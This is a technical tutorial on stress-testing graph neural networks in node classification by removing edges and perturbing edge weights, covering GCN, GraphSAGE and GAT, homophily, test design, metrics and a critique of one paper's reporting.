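# Testing graph neural networks by removing edges and adding noise to edge weights in node classification

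## How a graph neural network uses edges and edge weights

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours, the nodes one edge away. Much of the work on GNNs concerns node classification, the task of predicting a label for each node from features, edges and a few known labels. Because the calculation includes neighbours, a node's predicted label can change when an edge is removed or when an edge's weight, the number that records its strength, is wrong, even if the node itself stays the same. Two stress tests measure this effect, one by removing edges and the other by altering edge weights. Running or judging either test requires knowing where edges and their weights enter the calculation.

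### Citation networks and homophily

The usual test datasets are Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, citation networks in which each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. According to *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a paper's features in Cora are zeros and ones that mark which words occur in its abstract. PubMed instead uses TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the paper and rare across the collection. The label is the paper's topic in Cora and CiteSeer, and the type of diabetes it addresses in PubMed.

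*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats citations as undirected edges with a weight of 1. The model was trained on 20 labelled papers per class and tested on 1,000 others, with the features and edges of all papers available throughout. On Cora, this gave 140 training labels for 2,708 papers.

Citations help here because papers mostly cite work on their own topic. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and its simplest measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, showed that this fraction misleads when one compares datasets, because a graph with few classes, or with one dominant class, scores high by chance. They recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the chance level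 and rescales:

h_adj = (h_edge − c) / (1 − c), with c = Σ_k p_k²

Here p_k is the share of all edge ends that lie in class k, so c is the fraction of same-class edges expected if edge ends were joined at random. The correction can lower homophily drastically. A two-class dataset named questions has an edge homophily of 0.84 but an adjusted homophily of 0.02. The citation networks still have high homophily after the correction.

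| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,278 | 4,552 | 44,324 |
| Average neighbours per paper | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per paper | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Edge homophily | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy with edges (GCN) | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy from features alone | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

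The edge counts and homophily values come from Platonov and colleagues, who merged duplicate links and dropped links from a paper to itself. Kipf and Welling list 5,429, 4,732 and 44,338 edges for the same networks, so anyone who removes a tenth of the edges should say which edge list they used.

Kipf and Welling reported these accuracies for their network with and without the step that combines neighbours. Using edges raises accuracy by about 26 points on Cora and 24 on CiteSeer, but by under 8 on PubMed, where the network already does well using the words alone. Because edges add so little accuracy on PubMed, a GNN can look robust there regardless of how well it copes with removed edges or noisy edge weights.

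When homophily is low, using a graph's edges can give lower accuracy than ignoring them. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, built synthetic variants of Cora with controlled edge homophily. At a homophily of 0.7, Kipf and Welling's network reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a network that used only node features. At 0.1, its accuracy fell to 37.1%, while the feature-only network reached 74.9%. On a graph with such low homophily, deleting edges and retraining might well raise accuracy.

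### The GCN layer

Kipf and Welling's network is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. It stacks layers of the form

H′ = σ(S H W), with S = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

H is a table with one row per node and one column per feature; in the first layer it holds the word features. A is the adjacency matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, and 0 where there is no edge. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node a self-loop, an edge of weight 1 to itself, so that its own features enter the sum. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_i is the sum of row i of A + I, in other words the node's degree with the self-loop counted. Written out, the coefficient between nodes i and j is

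S_ij = (A + I)_ij / √(d_i d_j)

Multiplying H by S replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. W is a matrix of learned parameters that recombines the columns in the same way for every node. The function σ is a nonlinearity, usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The last layer uses a softmax instead, which turns the scores into class probabilities. Training adjusts W to fit the known labels but does not change S.

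Kipf and Welling chose this normalisation because a version that added the node's own features after normalising had eigenvalues as large as 2, so repeated layers could make the numbers explode or vanish. Dividing by degrees also makes the coefficient on one edge depend on all the other edges at both of its ends, which matters for stress tests.

Removing the self-loop lowered the accuracy of Kipf and Welling's network on Cora only from 81.5% to 80.5%. This doesn't quite show that a paper's own words are unnecessary, because a two-layer network passes them to the paper's neighbours in the first layer and back in the second. Still, most of the evidence for a paper's class on Cora comes through its edges.

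### GraphSAGE and GAT

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, proposed GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector apart from the summary of its neighbours:

h_v′ = σ(W · [h_v ‖ mean of h_u over the neighbours u of v])

The symbol ‖ means that two vectors are joined end to end, so W holds separate parameters for the node and for its neighbourhood. Averaging is one of several ways the method can combine the neighbours' vectors. To limit computation, Hamilton and colleagues also sampled neighbours at random, 25 in one layer and 10 in the other, whereas GCN uses all of them. The separate parameters help when neighbours are misleading. On the graph with homophily 0.1, Zhu and colleagues measured 72.9% for GraphSAGE, about double GCN's score.

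The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns how much each neighbour counts:

h_v′ = σ(Σ_u α_vu W h_u), with α_vu = softmax over u of LeakyReLU(a · [W h_v ‖ W h_u])

The sum runs over v and its neighbours. The vector a contains learned parameters, LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and the softmax makes the coefficients positive and sum to 1. The coefficients depend on the features at both ends of an edge, so the layer can learn to discount a neighbour whose words look out of place, but it cannot learn to recover a neighbour whose edge is missing, because the formula computes α only for pairs that the graph already links.

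Fixed adjacency aggregation means averaging neighbours with coefficients that the given graph determines and training cannot change. GCN is the standard example, whereas GAT learns its coefficients. GraphSAGE with a mean is harder to classify because it learns how to weigh a node against its neighbourhood but gives every sampled neighbour an equal share, whatever its features. The phrase comes from *RW-NSGCN* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to explain why GCN and some of its relatives scored below the paper's own model.

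### A six-node example

A six-node graph is small enough to work through the GCN formula by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form the left triangle, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the right one. A single edge joins node 3 to node 4. This edge is a bridge, meaning that removing it would disconnect the two triangles. All seven edges have weight 1. Each node's class is the triangle it belongs to, and its one feature is +1 in the left triangle and −1 in the right, so the sign of the output decides the predicted class. Six of the seven edges join nodes of the same class, which gives an adjusted homophily of 0.71, close to PubMed's.

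Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 4 and the others have degree 3, counting self-loops. In one GCN step with W equal to 1 and no nonlinearity, node 3's output is therefore the sum of four terms.

| Source node | Feature | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1/√(4·3) = 0.289 | +0.289 |
| 2 | +1 | 1/√(4·3) = 0.289 | +0.289 |
| 3 (self-loop) | +1 | 1/√(4·4) = 0.250 | +0.250 |
| 4 (bridge) | −1 | 1/√(4·4) = 0.250 | −0.250 |

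The total is 2/√12 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.577, which is positive, so the step puts node 3 in the correct class. Node 3's own feature and node 4's cancel, so the whole margin comes from nodes 1 and 2. The outputs of nodes 1 and 2 are farther from zero, at 0.955 each, and the right triangle gives the same values with a minus sign. The coefficients for node 3 add up to 1.077, so GCN's "averaging" is strictly a weighted sum, and the total of its weights varies a little from node to node.

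GraphSAGE would give node 3 the pair (1, 1/3), its own feature and its neighbours' mean, and leave W to combine them. With GAT the answer depends on training. Equal coefficients of 1/4 would give 0.5, and a layer that had learned to ignore neighbours of the opposite sign would give a value near 1. (The toy graph involves no training at all, so it can illustrate damage to a finished model but not what a model learns from a damaged graph.)

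Each GNN layer passes information one step along the edges, so a node's prediction in a GNN with L layers can depend only on nodes within L steps. These nodes are its receptive field. With one layer, node 1's receptive field includes nodes 2 and 3. A second layer adds node 4, and a third adds nodes 5 and 6. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers, so a prediction there usually depends on a small part of the graph.

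In any GCN, an edge just outside a node's receptive field can still shift that node's output a little. Here, the coefficient between nodes 1 and 3 depends on node 3's degree, which counts the bridge. Node 1's one-layer output therefore depends on whether the bridge exists, even though node 4's feature cannot reach node 1.

### Missing links, wrong strengths, and two kinds of weight

Topological perturbation changes which edges exist, in these tests nearly always by removing some. Weight perturbation keeps the same edges but changes their weights. In 2024, He et al. ran both kinds of test, removing edges they judged critical and adding noise to edge weights. For a GCN, setting an edge's weight to 0 is equivalent to removing the edge, since both give the same matrix A.

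Edges go missing or out of date because real graphs keep changing. Hamilton and colleagues point to systems that constantly have to handle new Reddit posts and new YouTube users, and a stored copy of such a graph is out of date almost immediately. Edge weights can be wrong when they have to be estimated. In *Graph Neural Networks*, Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020) describe a film recommender in which each node is a film and each edge weight is the correlation between two films' ratings, computed from the customers who rated both. That correlation is estimated from a limited sample, so the network trains on a graph that differs somewhat from the true one.

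In Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, an edge means that a citation exists, and every edge has weight 1. Adding noise to these weights therefore simulates measurement error that the original data could not contain. A test on a graph with measured edge strengths would be closer to the problem that motivates the noise test.

Noise in edge weights can affect a model only if the model uses those weights. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used code library, the GCN layer (*torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*) takes edge weights as an optional input that fills the entries of A. The layer sums those weights to get the degrees (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*), so raising one weight strengthens that edge and lowers the coefficients on the other edges at both ends. The library's GraphSAGE layer (*torch_geometric.nn.conv.SAGEConv*) takes node features and a list of edges but has no input for weights.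 The GAT formula of Veličković and colleagues has no term for them either. If the standard GraphSAGE is stable when noise is added to edge weights, that is not evidence of robustness, because the layer never uses the weights.

Machine learning also uses "weight" for a network's learned parameters. In the GCN formula, A contains the edge weights and W contains the learned parameters. A two-layer GCN on Cora with Kipf and Welling's 16 hidden units has 23,040 learned parameters in its two W matrices, while the graph supplies 5,278 edge weights. The literature uses "weight perturbation" for changes to either. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, train a GNN against the worst small change to its parameters, to find solutions whose error hardly rises when the parameters shift. *CAP* (2021) combines such parameter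 changes with changes to the node features. Neither method changes edge weights, so a good result from either is not evidence about what happens when A is wrong.

RW-NSGCN mixes the two senses of "weight". Its introduction describes "weight sensitivity" as a response to how training initialises and optimises the network, and cites both of these parameter papers, but its experiments perturb edge weights. In a stress test of the graph, weight perturbation means changing the non-zero entries of A. This doesn't change W directly, though a model trained on the altered graph may learn a different W.

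## Writing down the test before running it

A test that removes half of a graph's edges can give very different results depending on the other choices in its setup. On CiteSeer with half the edges removed, a GCN scored 57.0% in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) and about 68% in *Graph Hopfield Networks* (Rao, Wa and Athavale, 2026). Different data splits, tuning and ways of counting edges could each account for part of that gap. A tester who writes these choices down beforehand knows what the test will measure.

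### When the damage happens

In the GCN formula, the graph enters through S, and training determines W. A tester can therefore damage S alone, W alone, or both, depending on which graph the model uses in training and in testing.

| Design | Graph in training | Graph in scoring | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-time perturbation | clean | damaged | How does a finished model cope when its graph decays? |
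| Training-time perturbation | damaged | damaged | How well can a model learn from a poor graph? |
| Train damaged, score clean | damaged | clean | Does a poor training graph leave lasting harm in W? |

Research on deliberate attacks calls evaluation-time perturbation "evasion" and training-time perturbation "poisoning". Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, define them by where the altered adjacency matrix Ã appears:

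evasion: θ* = argmin_θ loss(f_θ(A, X), y), then score f_θ*(Ã, X)

poisoning: θ* = argmin_θ loss(f_θ(Ã, X), y), then score f_θ*(Ã, X)

Here f_θ is the network, θ its learned parameters, X the node features and y the known labels. In *Strong Transitivity Relations and Graph Neural Networks*, Mohamadi and Chehreghani (2024) used the remaining design. They removed or added up to 50% of the edges in the three citation networks, trained on the result and tested on the original graph. High accuracy in this design doesn't show how well the network handles edges missing at prediction time, because the test graph has all its original edges.

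Neither of the two common timings is reliably the harsher one. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran over 453,000 experiments in which they scored each altered graph twice, with the original model and again after retraining. One well-known attack, Nettack, changes edges so as to flip the prediction for a chosen node. With a single edge changed, ordinary GNNs misclassified 27.76% of the chosen nodes at evaluation time and 32.48% after retraining, so the chance to adapt did not help them. For models with a built-in defence the order reversed: averaged over budgets of one to five edges, the rates were 32.2% at evaluation time and 23.56% after retraining. (Nettack can add edges as well as remove them, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to a removal test.)

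Evaluation-time tests on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed can mislead because the test nodes and their edges are usually present during training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method could store the clean graph and swap it back in at test time, which would make the method perfectly robust but the test uninformative. The paper then demonstrates something close to this with a model trained on guessed labels for the test nodes, which an earlier model had derived from the clean graph. The model kept nearly constant accuracy on Cora under severe damage to the graph, because it had learned to match features to guessed labels and could ignore the edges.

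The remedy is to hide validation and test nodes during training, which is called the inductive setting. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also recommends this as the more realistic setup, in which the model trains on a clean subgraph and the damage affects the rest of the graph as it arrives.

A plain GCN doesn't use guessed labels, so it has much less opportunity to pass the test unfairly, but it can still do so by accident. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer has an option, off by default, that computes S once and reuses it on every later call. With that option on, deleting edges after training doesn't change the model's output.

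### Which edges, and how many

In the six-node graph of two triangles and a bridge, removing any one edge removes a seventh of the total, but the effect on node 3 can go in opposite directions depending on the edge. Removing the bridge takes away node 3's only misleading neighbour and raises its one-step GCN output from 0.577 to 1. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 3 instead lowers the output to 0.378.

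A test that removes "critical" edges needs a stated rule for choosing them. An edge might rank high because many shortest paths use it, because it is a bridge, or because the model's loss is sensitive to it. The tester should also state whether the ranking uses the model or the true labels, and whether it is updated after each removal, since every removal can change it. Ranking edges with the true labels simulates a well-informed attacker, while removing them at random is closer to the effect of careless record-keeping.

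An elaborate rule for choosing edges also needs to be compared with a simple one that uses the same number of edges. Ngo and colleagues included a naive attack that picks edges using only node degrees and features. It caused the highest misclassification rate of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evaluation-time settings against defended models on the citation networks.

Stating the amount as a percentage isn't enough either. Code libraries usually store an undirected edge as two one-way entries, which is why *To What Extent Does Quality Matter?* (Vatter, Rochau and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,556 edges for Cora, twice the 5,278 listed by Platonov and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069, the number in Cora's largest connected part. On the 5,278-edge version, "10%" can be interpreted in at least four ways.

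| Reading of "10%" | Effect on Cora's 5,278 edges |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the edges | 528 removed |
| A tenth of the one-way entries, drawn independently | about 53 removed, about 950 left one-way |
| As many edges as a tenth of the nodes | 271 removed |
| Every edge of a random tenth of the nodes | about 1,000 removed |

It is easy to remove only one direction of an edge by mistake. An undirected edge is stored as two entries in the adjacency matrix. If each entry is dropped independently with probability 0.1, only 1% of edges lose both entries, while 18% lose one and carry information in a single direction. The tester believes that a tenth of the graph has been removed, but 99% of neighbouring pairs are still connected in at least one direction.

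A limit on total changes across the graph also allows very uneven damage. Gosch and colleagues note that a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, allows 798 changes when the average node has 5.68 neighbours. That figure seems to count each edge twice, since Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore about 7,980 edges, 5% of which is 399. Still, 399 changes are enough to remove every edge from about 70 nodes of average degree. Random removal spreads the loss out, but a targeted rule may not, so a targeted test should state a limit per node or report how many nodes lost all their edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues set some of their budgets as a percentage of each node's degree, so at 70% a node with ten neighbours can have seven edges changed.

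### Whose edges, and which nodes count

A tester can leave the test nodes' own edges intact or alter them too. Vatter and colleagues, who studied errors in features, altered only training nodes. Doing the same with edges would show how bad records elsewhere in the graph harm training. Altering the test nodes' edges as well adds the direct effect on each prediction, which is usually what a person running a deployed model wants to know.

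Sparing the edges that touch test papers is hard on a small graph. If 1,000 of Cora's 2,708 papers are test papers, spread at random, about 60% of all edges touch at least one of them. Removing a tenth of all edges from only the other 40% would mean removing a quarter of that group.

The choice of nodes to score matters at least as much. Many attack studies use 40 target nodes: ten the model classifies with most confidence, ten it barely gets right, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues used 50, adding the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest, and cutting the random ones to ten. The high-degree nodes were hard to attack, and even undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of them. The model had classified all 50 nodes correctly before the attack, so its clean accuracy on them was 100% by construction. A 30% misclassification rate in such a test therefore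 does not mean that ordinary test accuracy fell by 30 points.

### How many runs

The split into training and test nodes, the model's starting parameters and the choice of removed edges are all random. Ngo and colleagues used the same five splits for every model, with three runs on each. Vatter and colleagues trained on three differently damaged graphs for each setting. Rao and colleagues averaged over ten seeds.

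With 1,000 test nodes and 80% accuracy, the random choice of test nodes alone gives a standard error of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or 1.3 points. This treats the nodes as independent, which linked papers are not. Using more splits reduces this error, but drawing more sets of removed edges does not. Comparing models on the same splits and the same removed edges cancels much of it. In an evaluation-time test, extra draws take very little compute because the model needs no retraining, so there is little excuse for using only one.

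The test description should also include how the models were tuned. On Cora and CiteSeer, Ngo and colleagues found that models tuned on clean validation data were generally more vulnerable than models with fixed default settings. For one pairing of attack and model, the misclassification rate differed by about 15% on average. On PubMed, tuning sometimes had the opposite effect.

### Clean accuracy and the no-edge control

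Two numbers have to stand beside any accuracy on a damaged graph. One is clean accuracy, from the same model, split and graph with nothing removed. The other is the no-edge control, the accuracy reached with every edge removed or by a network that sees only node features, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Together they give the share of the edges' benefit that survives the damage:

share kept = (damaged − control) / (clean − control)

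Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

| | Control at 50% | Control at 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from clean | 10 points | 10 points |
| Drop relative to clean | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Benefit of the intact edges | 30 points | 11 points |
| Benefit of the remaining edges | 20 points | 1 point |
| Share kept | 67% | 9% |

The damaged graph is still very useful if the control scores 50%, but if the control scores 69%, the model has lost nearly all the benefit of the graph, and discarding the remaining edges would barely change its accuracy. In that second case, accuracy would level off near 69% as more edges were removed and the model was retrained, which would look like robustness.

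Rao and colleagues tested a GCN on Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, and found that its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 89.1% when half the edges were removed. The control, an MLP that ignores edges, scored 88.5%, so the edges had added only 1.2 points and the GCN lost about half of that gain. Even "half" is rough, because the standard deviations across seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points. When a model's clean accuracy is this close to the control's, the dataset cannot test how much that model relies on edges.

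The two versions of the control can give different accuracies, and which one a curve should end at depends on whether edges are removed before or after training. If every edge is removed before training, S becomes the identity matrix and a GCN becomes an MLP. If every edge is removed after training, W still carries what the model learned with edges. Rao and colleagues report that removing all of Cora's edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13.6% of its clean value, to about 71%, while their MLP reached 60.0%. They don't say when they removed the edges, but the 11-point gap strongly suggests they did it at evaluation time. The gap probably arises because a GCN also receives the words of the labelled papers' neighbours during training, so W is fitted to more of the vocabulary than the 140 labelled papers contain. Both versions are worth reporting, because the MLP shows whether discarding the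 graph would be better and the GNN stripped of edges after training shows where an evaluation-time curve will end.

*Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds other controls. It compares a GNN on the true graph with one on a random graph that has the same number of edges, to test whether the true edges matter or whether averaging over any neighbors would work as well. It also tries random noise in place of the features. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) builds the control into the metric by reporting scores at 25% and 50% edge removal as gains over a baseline that uses transaction records and no graph.

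### Choosing the metric

Accuracy, the drop in points and the relative drop all come from the same two measurements, and authors mix them up. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) reports that a model "retains 46.91%" after losing half its edges at evaluation time. The 46.91% is the model's accuracy, down 5.76 points from 52.67%, so the model kept 89% of its clean accuracy, but the wording suggests that it lost more than half. Ngo and colleagues call a rise from 27.76% to 32.48% a 4.72% relative increase, but it is an increase of 4.72 points, or 17% in relative terms.

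Each of these numbers describes a single level of damage. A curve over several levels is better, and the area under it gives a single summary. Mujkanovic and colleagues measure only the area above an MLP's accuracy:

RAUC = ∫₀^{b₀} (c(b) − a_MLP) db

Here c(b) is accuracy after b edge changes, a_MLP is the MLP's accuracy, and b₀ is the point where the curve reaches the MLP's level. Damage beyond b₀ doesn't count, because it would be better to discard the graph by then. A score of 0% matches the MLP, and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% to 70% over the tested range, the score would be 50% with the MLP at 50% and about 19% with the MLP at 69%. Because the top of the scale is perfect accuracy and not clean accuracy, the score depends on how high accuracy starts as well as how slowly it falls. The share of accuracy kept is a better measure for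 anyone interested only in the fall.

### What the RW-NSGCN tests leave out

He et al. ran their critical-edge and weight-noise tests on a subgraph of PubMed. They tested GCN, an earlier GCN variant called SDGCN, and their own RW-NSGCN, which also samples non-neighbouring nodes. The paper gives one accuracy for each model under each attack, but gives clean accuracies only for the full PubMed graph.

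| Model | Under one attack | Under the other | Clean, full PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.83% | 77.82% | 73.87% |
| SDGCN | 85.33% | 88.18% | 75.26% |
| RW-NSGCN | 88.38% | 88.26% | 76.99% |

They do not give the rule for deciding which edges are critical, the share of edges they removed, the distribution of the noise, or the clean accuracy on the subgraph. Another person would need all of the first three to repeat the test, and a reader would need the clean accuracy to interpret it.

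The last column shows that SDGCN and RW-NSGCN both scored at least 10 points higher under attack than on the intact full graph. Attacks don't normally improve a classifier that much, so the subgraph was probably easier to classify, or the models had more labels to learn from. Either way, the full-graph accuracies cannot replace the missing baseline, so nobody can calculate how much either attack reduced accuracy.

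A no-edge control might have led to a very different interpretation of the results. With only 20 labels per class, features alone give about 71% on PubMed. With many more labels, *On the Equivalence of Graph Convolution and Mixup* (2023) reports 86.90% for an MLP and 87.94% for a GCN. If the subgraph test also used many labels, a network that never sees an edge could reach the 85% to 88% range that looks robust. In that case, RW-NSGCN's stable scores might come from the words in the papers, and the GCN's much lower scores would suggest poor tuning or a graph that hurt accuracy.

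He and colleagues abbreviate the attacks as TWPA and CTBCA, but they use the labels so confusingly in their text and figure that it is hard to be sure which accuracy belongs to which attack. They also describe SDGCN's change from 0.8533 to 0.8818 as a decrease, when it is a rise of 2.85 points. Perhaps they swapped two numbers or chose the wrong word. Either way, both accuracies were measured under attack, so the difference between them compares two attacks of unknown strength and doesn't measure the damage from either.

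The results support only a ranking of the models. RW-NSGCN scored highest under both attacks on that subgraph, beating SDGCN by 3.05 points in one case and by 0.08 in the other, a difference of less than one paper in a thousand. GCN came last both times, but fixed adjacency aggregation may not be the cause. No journal version seems to have followed the August 2024 preprint, so the missing details have probably never been published.

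### A specification someone else could repeat

A random-removal test on Cora needs about a dozen lines. The values here are examples, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Graph | Cora, 2,708 nodes, 5,278 undirected edges, all weights 1 |
| Split | Five random splits, 10% training, 10% validation, 80% test |
| Visibility | Test nodes and their edges hidden during training |
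| Model | Two-layer GCN, tuned on clean validation accuracy for each split |
| Timing | Evaluation time; W frozen, S recomputed after each removal, no caching |
| Selection rule | Uniformly at random, both directions of an edge together, self-loops kept |
| Amount | 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges: 528, 1,056, 2,639 and 5,278 |
| Test nodes' edges | Eligible for removal |
| Draws | Ten per split and level, identical for every model |
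| Clean reference | Same models and splits, no edges removed |
| No-edge controls | An MLP on the features, and the trained GCN with all edges removed |
| Report | Mean and standard deviation of accuracy at each level, drop in points, share kept |
| Files | Code, random seeds and the lists of removed edges |

For a test on critical edges, the selection line should give the exact ranking rule and how it breaks ties, and the results should include random removal of the same number of edges. For a weight-noise test, a description of the noise replaces the selection and amount lines, for example "add to each weight a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, use the same draw in both directions, and set negative results to 0". Negative results are set to 0 because negative weights can make a node's degree negative, and GCN takes the square root of that degree.

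## Removing edges at random

Random removal deletes each edge with the same probability, whichever nodes it connects. It simulates records that go missing for reasons unrelated to the task. A run at evaluation time has five steps.

1. Train the network on the intact graph and freeze W. Switch off dropout, which sets some numbers to zero at random during training.
2. List each undirected edge once and draw a random number between 0 and 1 for it.
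3. Delete the edges whose number is below p, in both directions, and keep the self-loops.
4. Recompute the degrees and S from the remaining edges, run the frozen network and record its accuracy on the test nodes.
5. Repeat with other values of p, other draws and other trained networks, and plot mean accuracy against p.

Reusing the same random numbers at every level makes the curve smoother, because every edge missing at 10% is then also missing at 20%.

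Step 3 removes a share p of the edges only on average. On Cora's 5,278 edges, p = 0.1 deletes an average of 528 edges, with a standard deviation of about 22, so deleting exactly a tenth instead makes little difference. On a graph with 50 edges, the same setting deletes an average of 5, with a standard deviation of about 2, so deleting an exact share is better.

An easy mistake in step 4 is to zero entries of the old S instead of recalculating it. Suppose a node and its four neighbours all have the same degree, so GCN gives each of the five terms a coefficient of 1/5. If the node loses two neighbours and the code keeps the old S, the remaining coefficients add up to only 3/5, whereas recalculating S would bring the total back close to 1. Keeping the old S therefore shrinks the node's values as well as removing neighbours, so the test no longer measures the effect of removal alone.

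### Why accuracy often falls slowly

Consider a layer that takes the plain mean of a node's neighbours. The node has d neighbours, and deletion leaves k of them. Every set of k neighbours is equally likely to survive, so as long as at least one does, the expected mean of the survivors equals the mean of the full neighbourhood. Only the spread changes:

variance of the survivors' mean = (s² / k) · (d − k) / (d − 1)

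Here s² is the variance of the feature among the original d neighbours. The formula gives 0 when every neighbour survives and s² when only one does. If most neighbours share the node's class, their mean still points towards that class on average, but a single draw can stray further from it. (GCN's coefficients depend on degrees, so the formula is only approximate there.)

Random deletion also doesn't depend on labels, so the expected share of same-class edges on Cora (its edge homophily) stays at 0.81 however many edges are removed. Adding random edges lowers it, because two papers picked at random share a topic only about 18% of the time. Doubling Cora's edges this way would cut it to about 0.5. *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that accuracy declines gradually under deletion and that severe random addition is harder to handle.

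The self-loop also reduces the effect of removing edges. Suppose a node has four neighbours, three with feature +1 and one with −1, and +1 is the correct class. If every term has equal weight and each edge is deleted with probability 0.5, the sign of the sum is distributed as follows.

| Node's own feature | Correct sign | Exactly zero | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (no self-loop) | 11/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
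| +1 | 15/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| −1 | 5/16 | 6/16 | 5/16 |

All three versions give the correct sign on the intact graph. After losing half its edges on average, the node is almost never misclassified if its own feature is right, but often is if its own feature is misleading. So the drop in accuracy from random removal comes largely from nodes whose neighbours had outweighed a misleading feature.

Averaging over neighbours is part of the reason accuracy falls slowly. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) instead adds up its neighbours' features, and this sum shrinks by about half when half the edges are removed. With half the edges of Amazon Photo removed, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.6% for GIN, but only from 93.9% to 93.0% for GraphSAGE. Their MLP, which uses no edges, scored 88.5%, so GIN kept 27% of its lead over the MLP and GraphSAGE kept 83%. This explanation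 assumes that they removed the edges after training, since a GIN trained on the thinner graph could adapt to smaller sums.

### Nodes with few neighbours

If each edge disappears independently with probability p, a node with d neighbours loses all of them with probability p^d.

| Neighbours | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 25% | 81% |
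| 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 6% | 66% |
| 10 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.1% | 35% |

If removing edges leaves a GCN node with no neighbours, only its self-loop remains, with a coefficient of 1. The network then classifies the node from its own features alone, as it would if every edge in the graph were removed.

For a rough estimate of the loss at each degree, suppose that removing all of a node's edges lowers accuracy by 10 points, whatever its degree, and that one remaining neighbour prevents the loss. If each edge is removed with probability p = 0.5, nodes with one neighbour would lose 5 points on average and nodes with four would lose about 0.6. The real losses should be larger, because a single remaining neighbour can belong to another class.

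Using a graph's average degree can underestimate how many nodes become isolated. If half the nodes have one neighbour and half have seven, the average is four, and going by the table, 6% of nodes would end up isolated at p = 0.5. In fact about 25% do, nearly all of them nodes that started with one neighbour. In general, the expected share of isolated nodes is at least p raised to the average degree, and it rises as the degrees become more unequal.

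A tester should split the results by degree. The test nodes can be grouped by their degree in the intact graph, for example 1, 2, 3–4, 5–9 and 10 or more, with clean accuracy, damaged accuracy and no-edge accuracy reported for each group. Multiplying a group's drop in accuracy by its share of the test nodes gives its contribution to the total drop. Grouping by the degree that remains after deletion would mix nodes that always had few neighbours with nodes that lost many edges. Accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. With 50 nodes and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 points, so several data splits are necessary.

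*Stability of Graph Neural Network* (Brown, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, provides experimental evidence for the role of degree. Brown trained a three-layer network on Cora, then changed the graph and measured how much the network's outputs changed. The network was related to GCN, but each layer could reach nodes several steps away, with separate parameters for each distance. Deleting a single edge changed the outputs much more on average when the nodes it connected had few neighbours.

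The pattern disappeared when Brown deleted 100 edges at a time, probably because of how the results were plotted rather than how the network behaves. Brown plotted the change in output against the average degree of all affected nodes. With 100 random edges, that average barely varies between draws, so a correlation would be hard to detect. Grouping individual nodes by degree, instead of comparing draws by their average degree, would avoid the problem.

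### How much accuracy random removal costs

Ando and Tsugawa (2022), in *Effects of Random Errors on Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested a two-layer GCN on the three citation networks and on NELL, a knowledge graph with 65,755 nodes. They describe training the GCN on each damaged graph and averaging ten runs per level of damage. Accuracy fell almost linearly as edges were deleted, and was about 5% lower with half of them gone. With no edges left, accuracy was above 60% on every dataset. Compared with accuracy on the full graph, this was a drop of about 10% on Cora and 7% on PubMed.

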